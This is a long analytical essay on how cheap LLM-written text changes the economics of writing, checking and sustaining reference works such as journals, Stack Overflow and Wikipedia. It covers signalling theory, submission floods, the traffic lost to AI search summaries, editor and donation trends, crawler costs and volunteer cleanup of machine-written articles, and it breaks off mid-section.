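# Cheap plausible text and the economics of fact-checking and reference works

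## What it costs to write, to check and to keep a reference work going

A reference work is a body of text that people consult instead of finding something out for themselves. Wikipedia is the best-known example. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, does a similar job, as do the research archive arXiv, the journals and conferences that referee scientific papers, and the organisations that publish checks of public claims. In each, some people write, others (often unpaid) check what is submitted, and far more read the result. Large language models (LLMs) are programs that learn from a large body of text and produce new text on request. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they have changed the economics of all this work, though most of the economic theory needed to understand the change is about fifty years old.

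### Two costs that came apart

Writing cost is the time and money it takes to produce an article, answer, paper or claim, and checking cost is the time and money it takes to establish whether it is accurate and fit to publish. The two used to rise and fall roughly together. A long article with forty references took its author days to write and a careful editor hours to check, while a two-line answer took each of them minutes. An honest author also did much of the checking while writing, since summarising a source means reading it. Because only people produced text, there was seldom much more of it than the available people could check.

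An LLM can write an article with forty references in about a minute, but somebody still has to open the references and check them. Software can do part of that work, though people make most of the final judgements.

Scientific publishing has the clearest figures. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) reports that submissions to Elsevier rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025, and that Springer Nature's grew by more than 30%. In one large submission system, the share of review invitations that researchers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. LLMs can't be the only cause, because reviewers were already becoming scarce. At six ecology and evolution journals, the share of invitations that led to a finished review dropped from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. Checking also uses up some of the time that AI saves on writing. In one survey, 46% of the scientists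 who said AI saves them time reported spending more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

On a volunteer site, the person who saves time by using an LLM is often not the person who checks the output. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of Korean Wikipedia, cites earlier research in which LLMs made complex editing tasks easier to start but left editors to evaluate, verify and adapt the output. Experienced editors could draw on years of familiarity with the site's norms, while newcomers had to make the same judgements before they had learned those norms.

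### Effort as a rough sign of quality

Machine-written text can do harm even when it reads well, because it takes little effort to produce. Readers and moderators had been getting information from the effort that went into a text.

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer can pick good workers without seeing who is good. In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. Getting *y* units of education costs the weaker group *y* and the stronger group *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units and 1 to everyone else. A weak worker who studies up to the bar is left with 2 − *y\**, which beats a wage of 1 only if *y\** is below 1. A strong worker is left with 2 − *y\**/2, which beats 1 whenever *y\** is below 2. Any bar between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly, even though education adds nothing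 to their output in this example. The separation depends on the difference in cost. If studying cost the weaker group only *y*/2 as well, both groups would study up to the bar and the employer would learn nothing.

Moderators could also take a tidy, well-referenced answer as some evidence that its writer knew the subject. Someone who did could write one in an hour, while anyone else would need a day and usually gave up.

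By Spence's arithmetic, if a writing machine cuts everyone's cost to a tenth, the bar has to sit between 10 and 20 instead of between 1 and 2, and no bar works once the cost falls to nothing. Until then, a site could keep demanding longer and more elaborate submissions, but somebody would have to read them.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) applies when readers have no sign of quality at all. A "lemon" is American slang for a bad car. Suppose used cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart. At any price *p* (up to 2), only owners of cars worth less than *p* will sell, so the average car on offer is worth *p*/2. Buyers value that average car at only three quarters of *p*, so no car sells at any price. The seller of a good car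 suffers because supplying it raises the average quality on offer, which mainly rewards sellers as a group and hardly rewards that seller at all.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written for the economics prize that Akerlof and Spence shared with Joseph Stiglitz, treats signalling as a way out of the lemons problem. Signalling works less well when plausible text takes little effort to produce. The parallel with cars is loose, since most reference works are free and readers who lose trust go elsewhere, but another of Akerlof's examples is closer to the problem of checking text. Households in India, Akerlof wrote, had to pick through rice from the bazaar for stones of the same colour and shape as the grains, which sellers had added on purpose. The resemblance made the rice laborious to check.

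### A test on job applications

The best measurement of writing losing its value as a signal comes from hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used internal records from Freelancer.com, a site where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, split at the release of ChatGPT. They had an LLM score every proposal from the earlier period, and a large sample from the later one, on how closely it engaged with the job, and marked down proposals pasted from a worker's earlier application. They measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job and the application. Before ChatGPT, this averaged about a minute and a half.

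In that earlier period, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chances as much as cutting the asking price by $25.67, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. In the last months of the sample, the equivalent price cut was $14.85. Employers had good reason to give tailoring less weight, because it no longer predicted how well the worker would do. Before ChatGPT, proposals that took longer to write tended to be better tailored, and better tailoring predicted that the worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. Afterwards, tailoring didn't predict the rating. Proposals written with the site's own AI tool scored more than twice the old average for tailoring, and among these, the ones that took longer tended to be less tailored.

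Applications per job also rose from 29 to 63. Judging by their clicks, employers seem to have considered only about 17 per job, up from about 12.

Galdin and Silbert then estimated a model of the market before ChatGPT and removed the written signal from it. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The real signal kept more than half its dollar value, but the simulation removed it entirely, so these figures are better read as a limit on the effect. The total economic loss in the simulation was about 1%, and it fell on workers, whose gains from the market dropped by 4%. Employers came out about even because lower wages roughly made up for the weaker workers they hired.

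Another study of cover letters on the same site, *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), found that access to the site's AI tool raised a worker's chance of a callback. The letters of people who had written poorly before improved the most. This is compatible with Galdin and Silbert's findings, because each applicant can gain from a tool that leaves employers as a group knowing less. In *Labor market signals* (2026), recruiters who learned that applicants were using LLMs placed more value on good letters written by humans. The economist Bo Cowgill, interviewed in Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, argues that such tools can make differences in skill either clearer or harder to see, depending on the conditions. In Spence's terms, letters remain a useful signal if the tools help able people sufficiently more than they help others.

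Readers use an encyclopedia article for what it says, whereas nobody needs a cover letter once the hiring is over. A correct article that took no effort to write is therefore still worth having, if someone can establish that it is correct.

### Who submits, and what the moderators then find

A person deciding whether to submit something weighs the likely reward against the trouble. Let *p* be the chance of acceptance, *b* the benefit if it comes, and *w* the writing cost. The person submits when

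*p* × *b* > *w*

or, rearranged, when *p* is greater than *w*/*b*. Say that acceptance is worth an hour of the author's time. If writing takes half an hour, only people with a better than even chance will bother. If it takes three minutes, a one-in-twenty chance is enough. The people who would have submitted anyway still do, and the newcomers are by construction those with the poorer prospects. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026), a model of journals, uses a condition of the same kind.

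Authors decide whether to submit based on their own estimate of the chance of acceptance, which they tend to overestimate. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, cites a survey at a computer science conference where the median author put the chance of acceptance at 70%, while the true rate was about 25%. Lawford also cites a case that fits the prediction well. Submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose by 42% after ChatGPT appeared. Most of the increase came from manuscripts with a lot of AI-generated text, which editors were much more likely to reject without sending them to reviewers.

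In an invented example, a site receives 1,000 posts a month, of which 600 are good. Its moderators have 250 hours a month and need 15 minutes a post, so they can check everything, and they spend 25 minutes for each good post they find. When writing becomes easier, posts rise to 3,000, of which 700 are good. The moderators can still check only 1,000. If they pick at random, they find about 233 good posts, down from 600, and spend about 64 minutes for each.

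Moderators avoid choosing posts at random when they can. If they first skim every post for one minute, that takes 50 hours and leaves time for 800 full checks. Whether the skim is worthwhile depends on how well they can tell good posts from bad ones in a minute.

| Invented case | Full checks | Good posts found | Moderator minutes per good post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 posts, 600 good | 1,000 | 600 | 25 |
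| 3,000 posts, 700 good, picked at random | 1,000 | 233 | 64 |
| The same 3,000, after a skim that removes 80% of the bad and 10% of the good | 800 | 462 | 32 |
| The same 3,000, after a skim that removes 20% of the bad and 10% of the good | 800 | 204 | 74 |

If the moderators could skim perfectly, they would find all 700 good posts at about 19 minutes each, and the site would be better off than before the change. But choosing posts at random would work better than a poor skim. The damage therefore depends on both the volume and the loss of the signal, and skimming relies on exactly the surface features that LLMs imitate best. Achim cites a study of scientific manuscripts in which more sophisticated writing was associated with a higher chance of publication when humans wrote unaided, but a lower chance when they had used an LLM.

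Achim's own model reaches a similar conclusion. Researchers know how good their work is, but the editor sees only its scope. Reviewers offer more hours when they expect each hour to establish more. As papers become easier to produce, weak researchers can imitate strong ones more easily. The editor can deter them by asking for more ambitious papers, which take longer to review, or by giving weak papers more scrutiny than they merit. Either way, an hour of reviewing establishes less, so reviewers offer fewer hours. Past some point, the amount of verified knowledge stops rising and may fall, even though the editor makes the best possible choices. If the editor could see quality directly, the same technical progress would never reduce verified knowledge. The model makes the strong assumption that AI doesn't change the effort of reviewing, and Achim shows that better checking tools or better early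 screening relieve the problem. *Certification under Cheap Generation* adds that AI checks shorten the wait for review only if they save more work than the extra submissions create.

The other remedy is to discourage submissions, as the effort of writing did before machines reduced it. A journal can charge a fee, which acts like a higher *w*, or limit how many items each author submits, as arXiv did in October 2026. A limit leads authors to submit what they privately believe is their best work, so it works only as far as they can rank their own manuscripts. In Lawford's model, an author who has ten manuscripts spread evenly in quality between 0 and 1, and may submit only two, will choose a pair averaging about 0.86, compared with 0.5 for all ten.

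### Who pays for checking

Checked text is what economists call a public good, because people can use it without paying and using it does not use it up. Showing that a quotation is false costs the same whether ten people or ten million read the result. Society benefits a great deal from this work, but the person who does it captures very little of the gain, so the market alone would produce too little of it.

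Reference works have got around this by relying on readers' attention. A reader who visits a page may see an appeal for donations or an advertisement. A few readers notice a mistake, correct it, and become contributors. Contributors like to know that people read, use and credit what they wrote. Reference works get this support without charging for the text, but nearly all of it depends on readers visiting the page.

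*Good Question!* (2026) cites the "paradox of reuse" that Dario Taraborelli described in 2015, in which the more useful a site's content is to outside systems, the less reason people have to visit the site. It also reports that photographers on the image site Unsplash uploaded less and left at higher rates after their pictures went into an AI training dataset. In that case, recognition or control seems to have mattered more than visits.

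Making text easier to write can also help keep a reference work going. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026), a study of Stack Overflow, argues that AI lets some people who had only taken from the site start contributing to it. However, askers accepted a smaller share of these people's answers, so some of the contributions made work for others.

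### Flooding, reader diversion and training feedback

Arguments about AI and reference works often run together three effects that have different causes and need different remedies.

Flooding is a rise in submissions beyond what the people available can check. It can happen without any change in readership, as when a journal keeps all its subscribers but receives twice as many manuscripts as its reviewers can handle.

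Reader diversion happens when people get their answer from an AI system or a search page instead of visiting the source. One example is Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its ordinary search results. An encyclopedia written entirely by its own paid staff would receive no machine-written submissions, but it could still lose readers this way. The text that diverts them may be accurate, often because the encyclopedia it draws on is accurate.

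Training feedback is the effect that text written or degraded by earlier models has on later models trained on it. Pages that no moderator saw and hardly any human reads can cause it if a company collects them as training data. Researchers call the extreme form model collapse. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) notes that its severity in any field depends on how strongly AI-generated content flows back into training.

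The effects can still make one another worse. If the invented site with 3,000 posts and no skim also loses a fifth of its moderators because fewer readers come by to be recruited, it finds 187 good posts a month instead of 233, though each still takes 64 minutes. Flooding increases the moderator time needed for each good post, while diversion reduces the total time available, so a site that tracks only one of these will misjudge its position. A limit on submissions would help reduce the time per good post but would not add moderator time.

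### Can good answers run down shared knowledge?

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives the most developed formal account of how AI might weaken the incentive to produce shared knowledge. In its model, the damage comes from good AI advice, without any false text or flood of cheap text.

People in the model need both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of their own case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is worthless without general knowledge. When people put effort into learning, they gain insight into their own problem and add a little to what everybody knows. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of an engineer who tracks down a rare software bug. The engineer benefits from fixing their own system but gains little from writing up the solution on Stack Overflow, though it would help many strangers.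 Each person's contribution to general knowledge is so small that nobody considers it when deciding how hard to work. The AI advises only on the individual case.

The stock of general knowledge, *X*, then follows a simple rule from one period to the next:

1/*X*(next) = 1/(*X* + λ*Ie*) + Σ²

Here *e* is the effort each person makes, *I* is the size of the community that pools its findings, λ is how much a unit of effort teaches that community, and Σ² is how fast the world changes, making old knowledge out of date. Better AI advice lowers *e* because it already tells people most of what they would have learned about their own case through effort. The community's stock of knowledge then shrinks, which makes effort less rewarding and lowers *e* further.

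Whether the spiral ends depends on how sharply people cut their effort as the reward for it falls. When the stock of general knowledge, *X*, is close to zero, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to *X*², while the reward for effort falls only with the square root of *X*. If a 1% drop in the reward reduces effort by less than 4%, people still do enough to keep the stock from vanishing, and it settles at a lower but positive level. If effort falls by more than 4%, a small stock shrinks to zero, and so does a large one once the AI's accuracy passes a threshold. In both cases welfare eventually declines as the AI becomes more accurate, because further accuracy adds less and less while the loss of general knowledge matters more and more.

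Four is a high value, and real volunteers may be far below it. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) gives this as its main caution, because professional norms, curiosity and institutional duty can all keep people contributing when the private reward falls. The assumption that AI supplies no general knowledge is also open to doubt, and more so as the systems improve. Acemoglu and colleagues relax it in an extension where AI produces new general knowledge. The downward pressure on the stock of general knowledge remains unless AI's contribution is a perfect substitute for human effort, but the stock no longer falls to zero.

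In the model, pooling knowledge more widely always helps, which is an argument for maintaining large public reference works. But the benefit grows slowly in very large communities, where the accuracy at which collapse begins rises with the logarithm of the community's size. Doubling this threshold requires squaring the number of people who share what they learn.

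## Wikipedia's readers, editors and income

Wikipedia is a good place to measure reader diversion because its traffic records are public. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the encyclopedia and raises money for it, counts pageviews (page loads) and sorts them into human and automated. In October 2025 it announced that human pageviews had fallen by about 8% compared with the same months of 2024. Many people in the Wikimedia movement fear that AI answers will keep readers away, that fewer readers will then become editors or donors, and that the encyclopedia will decay as a result. There is good evidence that AI answers keep readers away, but little evidence for the later steps.

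### A fall that first looked like a rise

Readership seemed to be growing in 2025 until the Foundation corrected its data. In May, the pageviews it classed as human were 9% higher than a year earlier, and those from Brazil had risen from 275 million to 1.5 billion. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rise in May 2025 Reader metrics* (2025), a thread on the Foundation's public bug tracker, records how analysts found the cause.

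The filter missed the bots because it accepted any visitor with fewer than ten pageviews in its counting window as human before it ran any other test. The bots came from many network addresses and posed as many different browsers, so each apparent visitor stayed under ten. Some loaded pages so fast that a later test, for more than 30 pageviews a minute, would have caught them. Like most crawlers, they followed every link on a page, including links to "diffs", which show what changed between two versions of an article. To find the bots, the analysts listed the addresses from which many apparent visitors had requested diffs of the same article within a short time. In a trial on data from 25 May, near the peak, removing traffic from those addresses cut the supposedly human traffic by about 85%, to roughly its normal level.

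According to Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise*, the Foundation then applied its new rules to the traffic from March to August, and the revised figures showed a decline instead of growth. Marshall Miller, a product director at the Foundation, attributed the decline to AI search and social media.

The correction makes the 8% a little uncertain. On 12 April, before the surge, the trial version of the filter still removed 3–4% of traffic. The Foundation normally keeps its raw request logs for only 90 days, so it probably couldn't apply the new filter to 2024 traffic. Part of the 8% may therefore come from comparing a strictly filtered year with a loosely filtered one, although the analysts later reduced the number of real readers that the new filter caught by mistake.

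Later figures are less affected by this problem, and they show a steeper fall. *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026), a white paper commissioned by the Swiss Wikimedia chapter, reports that human pageviews in the first five months of 2026 were 11.7% lower than a year before. The figures from March onwards had gone through the stricter filter in both years. May 2026 had 12.4 billion human pageviews, the lowest monthly total since the current series began in 2015.

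Over a longer period, the drop looks recent. In the essay *Wikipedia at 25*, Henner (2026), a former chair of the Foundation's board, indexes yearly human pageviews of all Wikimedia projects to 100 in 2016. The index was 103 in 2020, 94 in 2022, 97 in 2024 and 91 in 2025. Estimates by the analytics company Similarweb fell much more steeply, by 22%, from 165 million visits a day in March 2022 to 128 million in March 2025. A visit can include several pageviews, so the two measures need not agree, but that fall is hard to reconcile with the index's drop of about 3% between 2022 and 2025. Henner suspects that undetected bots have been inflating the official count. If so, human readership began to fall earlier than the Foundation's figures suggest.

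The Wikimedia Foundation doesn't expect the readers to come back by themselves. In its draft plan for 2026–27, it describes traffic from Google as in "structural decline". According to Datta's *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan*, one of its goals is to keep the drop in pageviews from Google below 10% by the end of 2026.

### What Google's AI Overviews took away

Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024 but didn't start doing so in the European Union until early 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses that gap to estimate how many visits Wikipedia lost because of the overviews. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe. The study matched 499,927 English articles with their German versions and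 530,873 with their French ones, then counted the visits each version received from search engines between December 2023 and December 2024.

The paper uses a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in the German articles as an estimate of how the English ones would have changed without the overviews. Readers can work out the result by hand from the averages in the paper.

| Search visits per article per month | Dec 2023–Apr 2024 | May–Dec 2024 | After ÷ before |
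|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222.13 | 3,559.10 | 0.8430 |
| German, same articles | 624.45 | 556.75 | 0.8916 |

Dividing 0.8430 by 0.8916 gives 0.9455, so English search traffic was 5.45% lower than it would have been if it had changed by the same proportion as German traffic. The same calculation for French gives 4.82%. The paper's regression gives the same estimates, and its standard errors imply a range of roughly 3% to 8% for the German comparison and 2% to 7% for the French one.

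The German articles lost 11% of their search visits without any overviews, so something other than overviews caused most of the fall in the table. Seasonal changes may account for part of it. The choice of articles may too, because the sample included only articles with search traffic in each of the first five months, and interest in some topics fades after that.

Seasonal differences are also the main reason for caution about the estimate. The data begin in December 2023, so they include no earlier summer for comparison. If English readership always falls more than German readership between May and December, the method would count the difference as an effect of the overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found no significant effect when they repeated the analysis as if the overviews had arrived in March 2024. The result also holds if the two languages drifted apart for unrelated reasons,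 as long as the drift in each later month was no more than 40% of the largest monthly change seen before May (35% for French). A comparison with Japanese articles, which stops before the overviews reached Japan in August 2024, gives a fall of 16.53%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat this only as support for the direction of the effect, because the Japanese readership is so different. It also shows how much the size of the estimate depends on the comparison language.

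### Why the effect of each overview may be larger

The estimates of about 5% are averages that include many visits no overview could have affected. Some readers were outside the United States, some used other search engines, and Google showed overviews for only some searches. If overviews reduce visits wherever they appear, the effect on visits from searches that displayed one must be larger than the average.

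By a rough calculation, about 40 of every 100 search visits to English Wikipedia would come from the United States, and about 36 of those through Google. Later audits that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite found overviews on about 18% of Google searches. At that rate, only six or seven of the 100 visits would have been exposed to one. To reduce the total by five visits, the overviews would have had to eliminate about four out of five of the exposed visits.

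That is implausibly high. Overviews probably appeared much more often on the factual questions that lead people to Wikipedia, and Google also extended them to many other countries during the second half of 2024. Alternatively, something besides the overviews may have been reducing English traffic.

A field experiment avoids much of this uncertainty. According to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, Agarwal and Sen (2026) followed 1,000 users for two weeks and found that overviews substantially reduced clicks on ordinary search results and increased the number of searches that ended without a click. These effects were considerably larger than those on Wikipedia. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that this may be because other publishers lose more than Wikipedia does, because the volunteers were unusually active and knowledgeable, or because overviews appeared more often in the experiment. The experiment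 also measured how searchers' behaviour changed over two weeks, whereas the Wikipedia study measured what a publisher lost when Google changed its default.

Google disputes the claim that overviews take traffic from publishers. It argues that they make searching easier, so people search more, and that their links send readers to helpful pages. Google News seems to have brought readers to Spanish news publishers, whose traffic fell when the service became unavailable in Spain. But a news aggregator gives people a reason to click, whereas an overview may already contain the answer. Wikipedia's search traffic fell even though it is among the sources that AI summaries cite most often. Still, visibility seems to matter, since activity in Reddit communities rose after exposure to the overviews.

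Google has a stronger case on whether anyone is worse off, because someone who gets a correct answer without opening a page saves time. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measured visits and did not try to value the time saved.

### How much of the decline AI explains

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan average their two estimates to calculate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million search visits a month. Seets, Lieb and Smith put Wikipedia's human pageviews at about 508 million a day over the past decade, 49% of them in English (*Wikipedia at 25*, Pew Research Center, 2026). That is about 7.6 billion English pageviews a month, and the loss is about 1.3% of that.

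The true loss is probably somewhat larger, because people who arrive from a search engine often go on to other articles. About 40% of Wikipedia's traffic is clicks from one article to another. If each lost visit also meant losing a proportionate share of those clicks, the total loss would be nearly 170 million pageviews a month, or 2.2%.

An effect of 1% or 2% in 2024 is much smaller than the 8% fall in 2025, and part of it was already in the Foundation's 2024 baseline. But by 2025 the overviews had spread to more than 100 countries, and the estimate excludes chatbots. AI could therefore explain most of the later decline, though nobody has measured its share.

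Most of the other evidence suggests that changes in search reduced Wikipedia's traffic, but it doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of Google's earlier changes. Tarkowski and Valdelli cite an analysis in which visits from Google fell by 22% between 2022 and 2025, enough to account for nearly all of Wikipedia's loss of human traffic in that period. Google has shown material from Wikipedia on its results pages since it introduced its Knowledge Graph in 2012, so some readers were getting their answers there long before AI wrote them.

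### Chatbots, views and edits

Chatbots divert readers without any search page, so their effect is harder to isolate. Reeves, Yin and Simperl (2024) made an early attempt in *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement*, using twelve language editions. Six were in languages whose speakers could use ChatGPT, including English, Arabic and Italian. The other six, including Farsi, Russian and Vietnamese, were in languages spoken mainly in countries where ChatGPT was unavailable for most or all of the study period.

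Reeves and colleagues found no general drop in Wikipedia's pageviews, visitors, edits or editors during the first year after ChatGPT's release. After adjusting for seasons and longer trends, they found that pageviews had risen in five of the six languages with access to ChatGPT and in five of the six without it. The increases were mostly larger in the languages without access. They read this as a hint that ChatGPT had slowed growth, but it is only a hint because the languages differ in many other ways. The data also end in January 2024, before AI Overviews existed.

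Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, suspected that totals for a whole language edition would hide losses on particular subjects. They took 2,206 popular English articles created since January 2020 and had GPT-3.5, the model that most ChatGPT users had in 2023, write an encyclopedia article for each title. They scored each version's similarity to the real article and split the articles at the median score. If chatbots were replacing Wikipedia, the articles that the model could imitate should have lost readers.

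In their first six months, articles that the model imitated well received about 29,000 fewer views a month after ChatGPT's launch than they would have if they had followed the other articles' trend. They also received about seven fewer edits a month, but the standard error was nearly four, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Among articles older than ten months, Lyu and colleagues found a loss of views but no reliable difference in edits.

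The loss of views is relative, since views of the articles that GPT-3.5 imitated well barely changed while views of the others rose. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so it didn't cover many of the events that the newest articles described. The articles that the model imitated poorly must often have been about recent news, and they may have gained readers for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

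Both studies find more change among readers than among editors. Lyu and colleagues suggest this is because most readers want a quick fact, which a chatbot can supply, while contributors have other motives, such as reciprocity. They also warn that editors may react more slowly.

### Do fewer readers mean fewer editors?

Henner argues that Wikipedia's editing depends on its readers, because they supply both new editors and the audience that keeps existing editors going. Henner's figures for all Wikimedia projects can be used to test the claim about new editors. In the table below, the third row is calculated from the first two, and the 2025 figures cover only the months available when Henner wrote.

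| | 2016 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pageviews a year | 194 billion | 192 billion | 177 billion |
| New accounts a month | 317,000 | 286,000 | 202,000 |
| New accounts per million pageviews | 19.6 | 17.9 | 13.7 |
| Edits a month | 15.6 million | 21.6 million | 21.4 million |

New accounts fell by 36% between 2016 and 2025, while pageviews fell by only 9%. If people had kept registering at the 2016 rate per pageview, they would have opened about 289,000 accounts a month in 2025. The loss of pageviews therefore accounts for about a quarter of the drop in registrations, and the rest comes from readers who still visit but are less likely to open an account.

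Some of the reasons are older than ChatGPT. Henner points to the move from desktop computers to phones, to younger people who scroll through short items and seldom search, and to anti-vandalism tools that, according to research from 2013, turned away well-meaning newcomers. Henner argues that AI has sped up the decline but did not start it.

The registration figures fit that description fairly well. New accounts fell by about 2% a year from 2016 to 2021 and by about 8% a year from 2021 to 2025. The readership figures fit it less well, since pageviews hardly fell before 2021. Henner finds an older decline in readership by comparing pageviews with the number of internet users, which rose by 83% between 2016 and 2025. One commenter on the essay objected that this comparison includes new internet users in places such as China, where the government blocks Wikipedia. Growth in their numbers is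 little evidence of whether Wikipedia is losing relevance elsewhere.

In the short run, readership and registrations can move closely together. When people stayed at home in April 2020, pageviews rose by 25% and new accounts by 28%, though neither increase lasted. People also had more free time that month, so the larger audience may not have caused the extra registrations.

Fewer new accounts have not led to less editing so far. Edits rose by 37% from 2016 to 2025, though they have barely changed since 2021. The number of edits per new account rose from 49 in 2016 to 106 in 2025. Henner concludes that a shrinking group is doing more of the work and that each experienced editor who leaves will be harder to replace. That is plausible, but a count of edits can't show who made them. Another commenter pointed out that the totals may also include Wikidata, Wikimedia's structured database, which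 would make them weak evidence about the encyclopedia itself.

Counts of active editors don't settle the question either, because they use different methods and can't be combined to show a trend. Seets and colleagues cite more than 600,000 accounts that had made an edit in the previous 30 days, 45% of them on English Wikipedia. In its draft plan, the Foundation gives an average of about 273,000 editors for 2024–25, including an allowance for people who edit without an account. The Foundation does report in the plan that the most active administrators and other editors with special permissions are not being replaced fast enough. These editors do much of the checking, including removing machine-written articles.

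Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite earlier research, including a study of Chinese Wikipedia, which suggests that people contribute more when they have a larger audience. This supports Henner's view that editors need to see people reading their work. But we can't tell from it how much less editors would contribute if their audience shrank by 8% or 12%, or whether they would feel encouraged if they knew that AI systems were passing their work on to more people than ever. The Foundation is considering giving editors figures on how often other sites link to their pages.

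### Do fewer readers mean less money?

Almost all Wikimedia revenue comes from individual donations, and banners on Wikipedia's pages bring in much of it. The Foundation estimates that about 1.5 billion people read Wikipedia each month. It had about 7.7 million donors in the year to June 2024, or 0.51% of that readership. If readership fell by 8% and the same proportion gave, the Foundation would lose about 600,000 donors. To still have 7.7 million, it would need about 0.56% of readers to give.

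That may be achievable. The readers lost to AI answers are probably those who wanted a single fact, and they may have been the least likely to donate. The Foundation can also ask for donations more effectively. The Wikimedia Foundation (2025) reports that 11% of its budget goes to donor support. According to Datta, it now aims to increase sign-ups for recurring donations by at least 8%. Recurring gifts continue whether or not the donor visits the site, so a loss of readers could take years to show in the accounts.

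The clearest recent figures come from Wikimedia Deutschland, the German chapter, which raises money from German readers and passes part of it to the Foundation. It passed on €10.7 million in 2025, up from €9.7 million in 2024, although Wikipedia's human readership fell worldwide in 2025. This is weak evidence about donations, because the amount also depends on how much the chapter decides to forward, but it shows no sign of donations falling along with pageviews.

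### What the crawlers cost

Human visits are falling, while automated traffic remains very high. Seets and colleagues count more than 88 billion automated pageviews in 2025. Their sources include search engines, companies collecting training data, and AI systems that fetch pages while composing an answer.

Bots account for 35% of pageviews but 65% of the most expensive traffic, according to *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, a presentation by two Foundation managers, Petrillo and Müller. On these figures, a bot's pageview is about three and a half times as likely as a person's to be expensive. The Foundation has two main data centres and five smaller caching centres that keep copies of pages in demand. People tend to want the same pages at the same time, so a caching centre can usually supply them cheaply. Bots' pageviews cost more because crawlers also request obscure articles that nobody has opened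 for months, which the main data centres have to supply.

Bandwidth use has also grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because bots download images and video. Some crawlers disguise their identity, evade limits on how fast they may load pages, or ignore the file that lists what they should not crawl on a site. The Foundation's engineers have to find and block these crawlers by hand, and the Foundation wants to halve the time they spend on this.

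Publishers now get fewer readers in return for being crawled by Google. Tarkowski and Valdelli cite data on publishers in general from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. In 2020 Google crawled two pages for every visitor it sent to publishers. By the middle of 2025 it was crawling 18.

### Charging the companies that reuse the text

The Foundation can't charge for the articles, because their licence lets anyone copy them, including for profit. As Petrillo and Müller put it, "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not". So since 2021 the Foundation has sold Wikimedia Enterprise, a service that gives heavy users a fast, reliable and well-formatted supply of the same material. Google was the first paying customer. By July 2026 the Foundation was also charging Meta and slowing down some scrapers, according to The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul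 of the Internet* (2026).

A company that can copy the text without paying will buy Enterprise only if it is better or less trouble than scraping. Blocking disguised crawlers therefore helps Enterprise sales as well as reducing the load on the servers, and the Foundation's plan for 2026–27 includes moving more commercial bots onto Enterprise. But the blocks can also catch researchers and volunteers who use automated tools, because their traffic looks much like that of commercial crawlers.

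Enterprise earned $3.4 million in 2023–24, up from $3.2 million the year before. Henner puts the 2023–24 figure at 1.8% of the Foundation's revenue, which implies a total of about $190 million. If the rest fell by 8%, in line with pageviews, the Foundation would lose about $15 million a year, more than four times what Enterprise earned.

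## Removing machine-written articles from English Wikipedia

Since ChatGPT appeared, Wikipedia's experienced editors, whom it is struggling to replace, have also had to find, check and often remove articles written by LLMs. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal contract under which editors put real effort into their contributions so that others needn't clean up after them. A contributor who uses an LLM can skip that effort, and nobody can tell at a glance.

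Wiki Education is a non-profit that brings students and academics to Wikipedia as new editors. In its account of a panel discussion, *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), its chief technology officer, Sage Ross, adds that LLMs help people promote a company or a cause, because imitating an encyclopedia's neutral tone used to take them work.

### From a suspicious sentence to a deletion

In 2023 a few volunteers founded WikiProject AI Cleanup. According to 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*, they had noticed unnatural writing in articles and learned some of ChatGPT's catchphrases by reproducing similar styles with it. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes how the volunteers work now, based on the project's guide and an interview with its co-founder Ellia Lebleu.

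Any editor can report a suspected machine-written article, and since December 2025 an automatic filter has also logged edits that look machine-written. The plainest sign is a chatbot's remark to its user, left in by someone who never read the text. Weaker signs include bold words and bulleted lists in odd places, curly quotation marks, and adjectives such as "breathtaking". People write like this too, so volunteers can use these signs only to decide which sentences to check first.

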